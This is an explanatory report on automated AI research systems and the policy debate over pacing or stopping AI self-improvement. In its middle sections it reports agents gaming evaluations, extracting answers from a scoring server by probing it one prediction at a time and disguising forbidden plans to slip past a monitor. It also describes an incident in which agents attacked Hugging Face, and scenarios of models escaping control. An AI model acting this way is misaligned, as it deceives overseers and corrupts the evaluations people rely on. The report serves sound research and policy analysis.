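AlphaEvolve requires an evaluator that can run each candidate, so Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments. Large quantum programs are also hard to evaluate because ordinary computers can't simulate them and today's quantum computers are too small to run them.

Google DeepMind got around this in November 2026 by using mathematical proof instead of a test run. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of agents that wrote quantum programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person wrote an exact specification of what the program had to do. The agents then had to supply a program, a proof that it met the specification, and a proof of how much computation it would need. They shared results through wikis and discussed ideas at conferences they held among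 themselves.

Compared with existing quantum programs, the agents reduced the computing resources needed for a simulation relevant to fusion energy by a factor of 11, for one of light-sensitive chemistry by 8 and for one of the breakdown of drugs in the body by 2.5. Their largest gain, a factor of 290, was in a basic arithmetic operation. The fusion program still needs 4,338 error-corrected quantum bits, down from 5,650. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) also presents the work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), the agents ran on Gemini 4, and people chose the research directions, wrote the specifications and supervised progress.

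This work shows that researchers can sometimes make a problem checkable when it did not look checkable. Doing so required a library of quantum programs in Lean, and the proofs guarantee only that a program meets its specification. If the specification uses the wrong physical model of the fusion fuel, Lean will still accept a program that meets it.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic has applied the same approach to alignment. People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this directly before such systems exist, so they use a weak model in place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a much stronger model learns from those labels. The strong model might copy the weak model's mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and do it better than the weak model. The weak-to-strong problem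 is how to get the second outcome.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score when it learns from the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

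The models were small so that each experiment would take less than two hours. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had about four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained the student and analysed the results. Each worked in its own closed computing environment and submitted its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings in a shared forum and saved their code where the others could reuse it.

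Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the example with 60% and 80%, the researchers' method would bring the student to 64.6% and the agents' method to 79.4%.

One of the agents' simpler ideas, which reached 0.75, was to discard half of the training examples. The strong model represents similar answers in similar ways even before it learns the task. If the weak model labels an example differently from most of its neighbours in that representation, the label is probably wrong. The agent combined this clue with several others to select the half that looked most trustworthy, and trained the strong model only on those examples.

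The comparison with people is less even than it appears. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Most importantly, the agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents practise on the test. An agent that can see its score hundreds of times will end up with a method that suits that test, even if it never sees the answers.

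How well the ideas worked elsewhere is therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, and the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' description matches one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they didn't adapt it well enough to the larger model. The agents had solved the small problem almost completely, but Anthropic couldn't show that anything they produced was useful in a real product.

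The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in several hundred hours.

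Wen and colleagues also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps made them worse, because they could no longer run a quick test before committing to a full experiment.

### The August version

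Chen and colleagues published a broader study in August 2026 that used Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules.

They took several precautions against the problems of the earlier study. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator scored it on three to five tests. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap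 on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong study produced.

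For a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea for every one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, while each behaviour had between one and seven human ideas, and the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. It shows that many attempts with feedback can beat a few careful ones without it, but leaves open whether the agents would still win if the researchers had feedback too.

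In a further experiment, 30 runs started from the researchers' ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Starting directions had helped in earlier work, but here every agent first read a shared survey of previous research, which may have served the same purpose. People still chose the ten behaviours and the tests, so the experiment is evidence about choosing a method, not a problem.

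Chen and colleagues also returned to models of commercial size. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same audit, which covers only the ten behaviours, so the two versions of Opus may differ more in ways that nobody measured.

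The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. Agents other than Claude have cheated too. The Information reported on a test in which agents from several companies, including OpenAI, had to improve smaller models. Some trained the models on the final test's questions or downloaded models that somebody else had already trained.

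### Systems that no program can fully check

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses for questions that have no simple score, mainly in biology and medicine. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and several Gemini agents suggest hypotheses, criticise them and combine the better ones. Another agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses two at a time through simulated debates. The winners gain points, as in chess ratings, and the agents develop the highest-rated hypotheses further. The system searches the literature but does not run laboratory experiments.

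In its best-known test, a group at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question the group had already answered in experiments it had not yet published. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, produced in about two days, matched the group's answer. This is impressive, although the group had published part of the groundwork earlier and knew which question was worth asking. Google also reported that some of the drugs the system suggested for leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. Its researchers warned that the system may miss work that isn't freely available, and that failed experiments seldom appear in the literature. A more basic weakness is that the tournament measures how convincing a language model finds a hypothesis, which only an experiment can show to be true.

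The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is designed to automate the whole process of writing a machine learning paper. In the second version, from April 2025, a language model proposes an idea and writes several variants of an experiment. The system runs them and repairs or drops the ones that crash, and a language model chooses which results to build on. The system then writes the paper, and another model checks the figures.

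Sakana submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Human reviewers gave one of them an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance by the standard that human authors have to meet, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. But workshops accept far more papers than the main conference does, and Sakana had selected the three from a larger number. Its own researchers judged none of them good enough for the main conference and found mistakes such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong people. Peer review also wasn't designed to catch a system that can produce competent-looking papers for a few dollars each.

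Kosmos, which the American company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, works on data from the natural sciences. A scientist provides a dataset and a broad goal. Some agents then analyse the data while others read papers. They all record their findings in a shared summary, which the system uses to choose its next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves, on average, about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report links to the code or paper behind it, so a reader can check it.

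Independent scientists checked a sample of these statements for Edison and judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those based on the literature, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. This fits the concern that agents are better at carrying out research than at interpreting the results. Edison also reported seven discoveries, three of which reproduced findings that Kosmos had not been able to read. Scientists who used Kosmos estimated that a long run did about six months of their own work, but such estimates are easy to exaggerate. The company warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant, so running it several times on the same question is worthwhile.

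### How these systems differ from OpenAI's plan

| System | Subject matter | Who sets the goal | How results are checked | Length of unaided work | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | AI research first, with other fields later | OpenAI's staff | Tests for code; no general method published | Intern: some tasks worth a few days of a skilled person's time. 2028 system: larger projects | Mostly internal usage data |
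| AlphaEvolve | Mathematics, algorithms, computer engineering | User, who also supplies the evaluator | A program scores every candidate | Often days | Experiments on more than 50 problems, and savings at Google |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | Measurable alignment problems | Researchers, who also choose the tests | Separate scoring server, later with hidden tests | Five days in the first study, up to 48 hours in most of the second | Two studies with human baselines |
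| AI co-scientist | Biology and medicine | Scientist | AI tournament, then laboratory experiments by people | About two days in its best-known test | A few laboratory studies |
| The AI Scientist | Machine learning | Largely the system, within a broad topic | AI reviewers, then human ones | Hours | Three workshop submissions |
| Kosmos | Data from the natural sciences | Scientist, who also supplies the data | People check statements against code and papers | Up to 12 hours | Accuracy check and seven reported discoveries |

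OpenAI has described its research intern mostly through figures on how its own staff use agents, while the other developers have published experiments that outsiders can examine. Anthropic has also released the code for both of its studies. OpenAI's figures cover a much wider range of real work, but outsiders can't reproduce them or see what people would have achieved on the same tasks.

Although this section compares published systems with a company's plan, the laboratories' approaches overlap. Anthropic and Google use general coding agents in their own research and engineering, as OpenAI does. Anthropic says that its models now help develop their successors, and Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* presents a feature of the company's coding tool as an aid to scientific work. The agents in Anthropic's studies were general models with a few extra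 tools, and they worked best when nobody prescribed their steps. OpenAI could give Codex the same problems, because the studies depended on having a score and did not require a different kind of AI.

The important question is therefore how much research people can turn into problems with a reliable score. Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to replace having and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. Their results support this, because the agents needed only days to exhaust a test on which the researchers had spent considerable effort. Anthropic hopes eventually to automate some evaluation design too. If weak-to-strong methods became good enough, people could use them to train agents to judge vaguer things, such as whether a research project is well planned, even though their own judgements were unreliable. So far, the method Anthropic tried at full scale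 has made no measurable difference.

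## The case for slowing or stopping automated AI research

Many people who want to slow automated AI research do so because they think OpenAI's plan may work. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems are becoming able to do AI research.
2. Once they do most of it, AI's capabilities may rise faster than alignment research and public institutions can follow.
3. A serious mistake at that point may be impossible to undo.
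4. Developers should therefore put off automating the research, or governments should forbid it, until there is good evidence that it is safe.

Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion, because delay has its own drawbacks and may be hard to enforce.

### Whether AI research is becoming automatic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. Some outside evidence supports this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

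Sceptics suspect the companies of exaggerating. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the RSI "hype train". The magazine also noted that Anthropic had called for a pause only days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company about to go public benefits if investors believe its product is frighteningly powerful. This is a good reason to discount what the companies say about themselves, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's finding.

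The case for slowing or stopping automated AI research applies even if the automation is only partial. If people still chose every research direction but agents did nearly everything else, laboratories might produce new models faster than anyone could make them safe. AI-assisted research, though faster, is still a long way from research without people, and Amodei agrees that AI cannot yet build its own successor unaided.

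### Whether capabilities would outrun control

In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes OpenAI's research and calls for caution. He writes that he is "concerned no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising so quickly. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Faster AI development is a problem for public institutions because their work takes a fairly fixed amount of time. If a government agency needs three months to test a new model and publish its findings, those findings describe a laboratory's latest model for nine months when the laboratory produces a new generation every year, but for only one month when it produces one every four months. Legislation takes even longer than testing.

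People who regard AI as a "normal technology" object that it will spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving society time to adapt. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) largely accepts this view for AI at about its 2025 level, which the company thought should face little additional regulation. OpenAI treated superintelligence as a separate case, in which ordinary regulation might not be able to do much.

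The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest for automated AI research. New technologies usually spread slowly because millions of people and businesses have to buy them, learn to use them and reorganise their work. When a laboratory automates its own research, only the laboratory has to adopt the technology, and it already has the computers and expertise. Society might therefore adapt to AI gradually while the pace of research inside a few laboratories changed within months.

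Another objection is that automated research would speed up alignment too, and Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest that it probably would. But those agents succeeded on problems where results could be scored, and Pachocki himself admits that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough. The objection therefore makes the outcome less certain, but doesn't show that it would be safe.

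### Whether mistakes would be irreversible

If a model on a company's own computers behaves badly, the company can switch it off and go back to an earlier version. This stops working once a model has copied itself to machines the company doesn't control. In automated research, a model with a hidden fault might also pass it on through the training data it writes for its successor, and deleting the first model would then not remove the fault.

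Amodei bases his warning on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser to him, thinks such fears are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei's forecast is a personal judgement. The July incident is good evidence that agents can pursue aims nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence about how much damage stronger agents would do or whether people could repair it.

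Advocates of delay can reply that even a modest probability of so large a loss justifies waiting. That argument would be decisive if waiting did no harm. The best answer to it is in Amodei's own essay, where he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, a year's delay would also do irreversible harm, because people would die who would otherwise have lived. The case for delay therefore depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI.

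### What the extra time would be for

People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

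This is a reasonable argument for delay now, but it doesn't establish when the delay should end. Pachocki wants laboratories to build up "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. He doesn't specify what a sufficient one would contain. If the standard were proof that nothing could go wrong, no laboratory could meet it, and the delay would be permanent. If each company judged its own safety case, it might end the delay on the date it had already planned.

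A delay could also create an overhang, because chip factories would keep producing chips and researchers would keep having ideas while it lasted. Progress might then jump when the delay ended. A developer's limit on training its next model is less useful if it only postpones a larger jump.

Competition makes slowing down harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing, because it takes the lead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. They all continue as a result, even if they would all prefer to slow down. An enforceable agreement can solve this problem, and most proposals for pacing try to create one.

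### The proposals to pace development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324, including Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. It said that frontier model development might one day speed up so much that the world would have to slow it down (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

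The signatories asked for a way to slow or stop automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies must slow down now. He proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and companies agree on common standards and limits, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. He said explicitly that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress.

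In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to rule out "full" recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace in general. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

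The speed limit bears most directly on automated research. Amodei points out that RSI covers a broad range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as filtering data, which he does not want to stop. At the other, each model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

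Such a wait slows research by less than its length, because the company can go on using its previous model. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days costs the company this much time:

time lost = w × (1 − 1/r)

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
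| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule is sensibly designed because it slows research only a little when a new model is slightly better, and much more when AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. But if each new model doubled the speed of research, 90-day waits would delay progress by a total of 270 days over six generations, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A longer delay would require the agency to use its power to lengthen the wait.

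Anthropic has adopted a version with a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment. Under the same assumption, it would gain six weeks over six generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates a gain of 84 days over six generations, but he assumes for the sake of argument that all progress stops during each wait. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to investor pressure to keep up in the race.

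Anthropic's other measures probably matter more for now. It has postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard Anthropic has given up a good part of its lead, but the delay is far shorter than the time he thinks alignment needs.

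### The proposals to stop

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whether or not its rivals do the same. He compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it.

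The fog comparison doesn't account for competing companies. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI continued, the danger from OpenAI would remain, and the people most worried about it might have less influence over it. But governments would find it much harder to ignore a leading company that gave up its business because it judged the technology too dangerous than one that only published essays about the danger. Whether stopping alone would help depends largely on how governments and the remaining companies reacted, and there is no precedent to judge by.

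Four nonprofit groups have asked a court to stop all the leading American developers. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings and agree with them, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Amodei's estimate of about 25% for the chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and they describe a "runaway process" in which AI improves itself until nobody can control or understand it.

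Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to prevent the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. That restriction closely matches OpenAI's 2028 goal and would prohibit it. The research intern might still be allowed, because OpenAI defines it as working under human direction, but the ban on more capable models would leave much less research for it to do.

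The plaintiffs make a strong point when they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. A company that thinks its product might kill everyone has a great deal to explain. But Amodei's 25% is an informal guess, and a court would need more to judge how likely the harm is. An order from a California court also wouldn't bind developers in China. The plaintiffs could reply that a danger created by others doesn't entitle these companies to create it too. That is a fair moral argument, but by making it they would give up the claim that stopping these companies would remove the danger.

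### The case against new restraints

Sacks doesn't object to AI companies slowing down, but he asks why they need the government's permission to do it, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He says Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down tomorrow if they think they are moving too fast. He thinks product liability should keep the companies careful without a system of government approval, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. European rules on such liability take effect on 9 December.

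Sacks also alleges "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep competitors out. Parts of Amodei's November outline could have that effect. Anthropic can easily afford audits, risk assessments and a team of resident evaluators, while a small company trying to catch up might not be able to. The waiting period fits the accusation less well, because it would mainly affect whichever company had the most capable model.

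Joint slowdowns also raise suspicions of collusion. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights the demand that companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that customers in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies' public support for pacing was an illegal agreement to restrain competition. Each company can slow down alone, as Sacks says, but the problem of competition arises because they would have to do it together. The suit suggests that doing so without the government carries a real legal risk.

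Liability is a good remedy for many of AI's ordinary harms but works poorly for the largest ones, because a company pays damages only after the event and only up to what it owns. A company that could never pay for the worst outcome has too little financial reason to prevent it. The nonprofit groups' complaint cites Anthropic's filing for its share sale, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

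Others share Sacks' distrust of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage recklessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticises Trump for denying that AI needs regulation and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. They have a better response to regulatory capture than Sacks does. If companies would write rules in their own favour, somebody else should write them, and the government can listen to Amodei's technical advice without accepting his draft.

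Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, though Swenson reports that he has expressed openness to more guardrails. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and it may now become more active.

### OpenAI's reasons for going ahead

Pachocki leads the effort to automate OpenAI's research, though he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. His two main reasons for pursuing automation are that it is "where the current path leads", so a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier has to work on it, and that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI built by others.

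Pachocki's first reason is a forecast, which does not by itself justify continuing. A handful of companies decide the current path, and OpenAI is one of the largest. The forecast may still be correct, since Anthropic and Google would probably continue if OpenAI stopped. But Pachocki also has to show that the result will be better with OpenAI at the front. He believes that being there lets the company influence how AGI turns out, and OpenAI has used its position to do some useful research on monitoring. Amodei, however, gives much the same reason for Anthropic's existence. Both companies continue, and each can cite the other as proof that stopping would achieve little.

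Kahn finds Pachocki's argument from defence circular, because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The criticism is right about the industry as a whole, but a little less convincing when applied to a single company. If reckless developers or criminals will have dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does, defenders need strong systems of their own.

Even so, the need for defence doesn't justify being first. Defenders have to keep up with the attackers they face, and if the leading laboratories all slowed down, those attackers would improve more slowly too, since many of them use or imitate the laboratories' models. Much of the urgent work also needs no new model. Pachocki writes that there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models already available. More capable models will help later only if they are aligned, and he says no laboratory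 has sufficiently solved alignment. OpenAI said in September that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

His reasons therefore support continuing research on defence and alignment, and keeping models strong enough for both. They don't support automating AI research as quickly as possible, and he himself calls racing forward at all costs "absurd". He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", and it did pause some training after the July incident. But OpenAI has a public date for its automated researcher, and he doesn't say in the essay what level of risk would make the company deliberately miss it.

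### What OpenAI wants governments to do

OpenAI's policy proposals would leave less to the company's discretion. In November 2025, it recommended that the leading labs agree on shared safety principles, and that labs and governments regularly measure and report AI's effects. OpenAI already thought the whole field might have to slow down as AI approached recursive self-improvement, and it wanted safety research to inform that decision.

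A blueprint for federal policy followed in June 2026, apparently also from OpenAI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would make a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, responsible for testing the most advanced models and measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Any rule that takes effect once AI research is automated to a certain degree needs such a measurement, and outsiders would have more reason to trust a public body than a company reporting on itself.

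The blueprint also appeals to the industry. It would turn recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and prevent states from regulating the same matters. Companies would have one set of rules instead of fifty, which is reasonable. But if Congress failed to update those rules as AI advanced, the states could not pass their own.

In the same month, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when safety and alignment needed time to catch up. In his September essay, Pachocki added that voluntary commitments should become widely mandated "safety bars" for continued development. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars, and a developer whose evidence fell short would have to wait before continuing.

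Together, these proposals could form a workable system. A public body would measure how automated research has become, a safety bar would determine what a developer must show before going further, and an international agreement would apply the bar to competitors abroad. Nobody has yet set the bar or given anyone the power to enforce it internationally, while OpenAI has a definite target for 2028.

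### Concentrated power

Pachocki also wants to prevent what his September essay calls "extreme concentration of power" in a world where a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. He had already raised this concern in March, and it would remain even if alignment were solved.

Large projects have always depended on many people's cooperation, and those people can object, resign or tell a journalist. The July letter mattered partly because the companies could not easily replace 1,324 of their own employees. If agents did most of the research, executives could ignore such a letter much more easily. Success at the part of alignment that makes an AI faithfully pursue whatever goal its owner sets would make this worse, because it would remove an obstacle to a bad owner. An AI with firm values of its own might refuse a bad owner's orders, but the few people who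 trained it would have chosen those values.

OpenAI's answer is to distribute the technology widely. Altman and Pachocki want everyone to have a personal AGI, and they argue that broadly shared power makes societies more resilient. Wide access would help people compete with large organisations in some kinds of work, but it would give them little influence over AI research itself. A subscriber with one assistant cannot match a company that runs thousands of agents on its own chips and decides what everyone else may use.

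Slowing down could reduce or increase this concentration. Extra time would let competitors catch up and legislatures decide who should control such systems, but expensive safety rules could leave the field to the few companies able to meet them. Withholding models can also increase concentration. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse, which is a sensible precaution, but a company gains an advantage when it uses a model that nobody outside can use. Amodei's waiting period would limit that advantage by keeping the newest model out of capabilities research for a time, though the company could still use it for other purposes.

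## Has OpenAI built its research intern?

The case for slowing down begins with the claim that AI systems are becoming able to do AI research. OpenAI made a fairly specific version of that claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced that it had an automated research intern, and Altman repeated it at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. The claim is probably true by the definition OpenAI published with the announcement. But that definition is easy to satisfy, except for the requirement that the system do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and only OpenAI can inspect the records needed to check that.

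The evidence is in two reports. OpenAI released the first, *Research acceleration*, with the announcement in September, using data mostly from January to mid-August. It published the second, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November, continuing the account into October. *Research acceleration* describes the coding agents that research staff use throughout the day, rather than presenting the intern as a separate model or product. These agents change whenever OpenAI improves a model or the software around it. An outsider therefore can't test the intern the way they could test a named model.

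Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". The figures therefore deserve close reading, but not dismissal, because some are unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI writes that its agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks, and it calls its measurements preliminary.

### How OpenAI counts a success

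OpenAI uses an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether other agents succeeded at what researchers asked them to do. The September report counts only tasks with a "ground truth outcome", meaning a fact that settles whether the agent succeeded. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to restart a crashed training run, the researcher can check whether the run restarted. Success is harder to judge when the researcher asks why a promising method did worse than expected, because the agent may return a fluent explanation that nobody can confirm for weeks.

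OpenAI leaves sessions with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. Suppose the classifier examines 100 sessions and finds 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 that it can't classify. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40%, if all the undecided sessions failed, to 60%, if they all succeeded. The undecided sessions probably include more than their share of analysis and interpretation, where agents have done worst in other tests.

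It is also unclear whether an AI can grade this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that an automated grader is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace human evaluation of absolute ability. In one case, GPT-5.5 produced a fake image of a three-dimensional design, and a grader could catch the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, which a grader that can't operate the software well won't do. OpenAI's classifier has an easier job, since research sessions mostly leave code and logs that an agent can read. Still, the same reasoning suggests that changes in OpenAI's success rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

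The other half of the measurement is difficulty, which OpenAI judges by an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI asked three language models to estimate how many hours of human effort went into changes to a codebase. The models' rankings of the changes by time matched closely, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. With a gap that large, one model's estimate for a task could be three hours and another's seven and a half, which would move the task into OpenAI's next band. Likewise, a task estimated at three days might take a skilled researcher little more than one. OpenAI's bands are probably good for separating short tasks from long ones but much less reliable for establishing that a particular task would take a person "a few days".

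### What the agents finish without help

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from November. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the rates may not match those in its September report.

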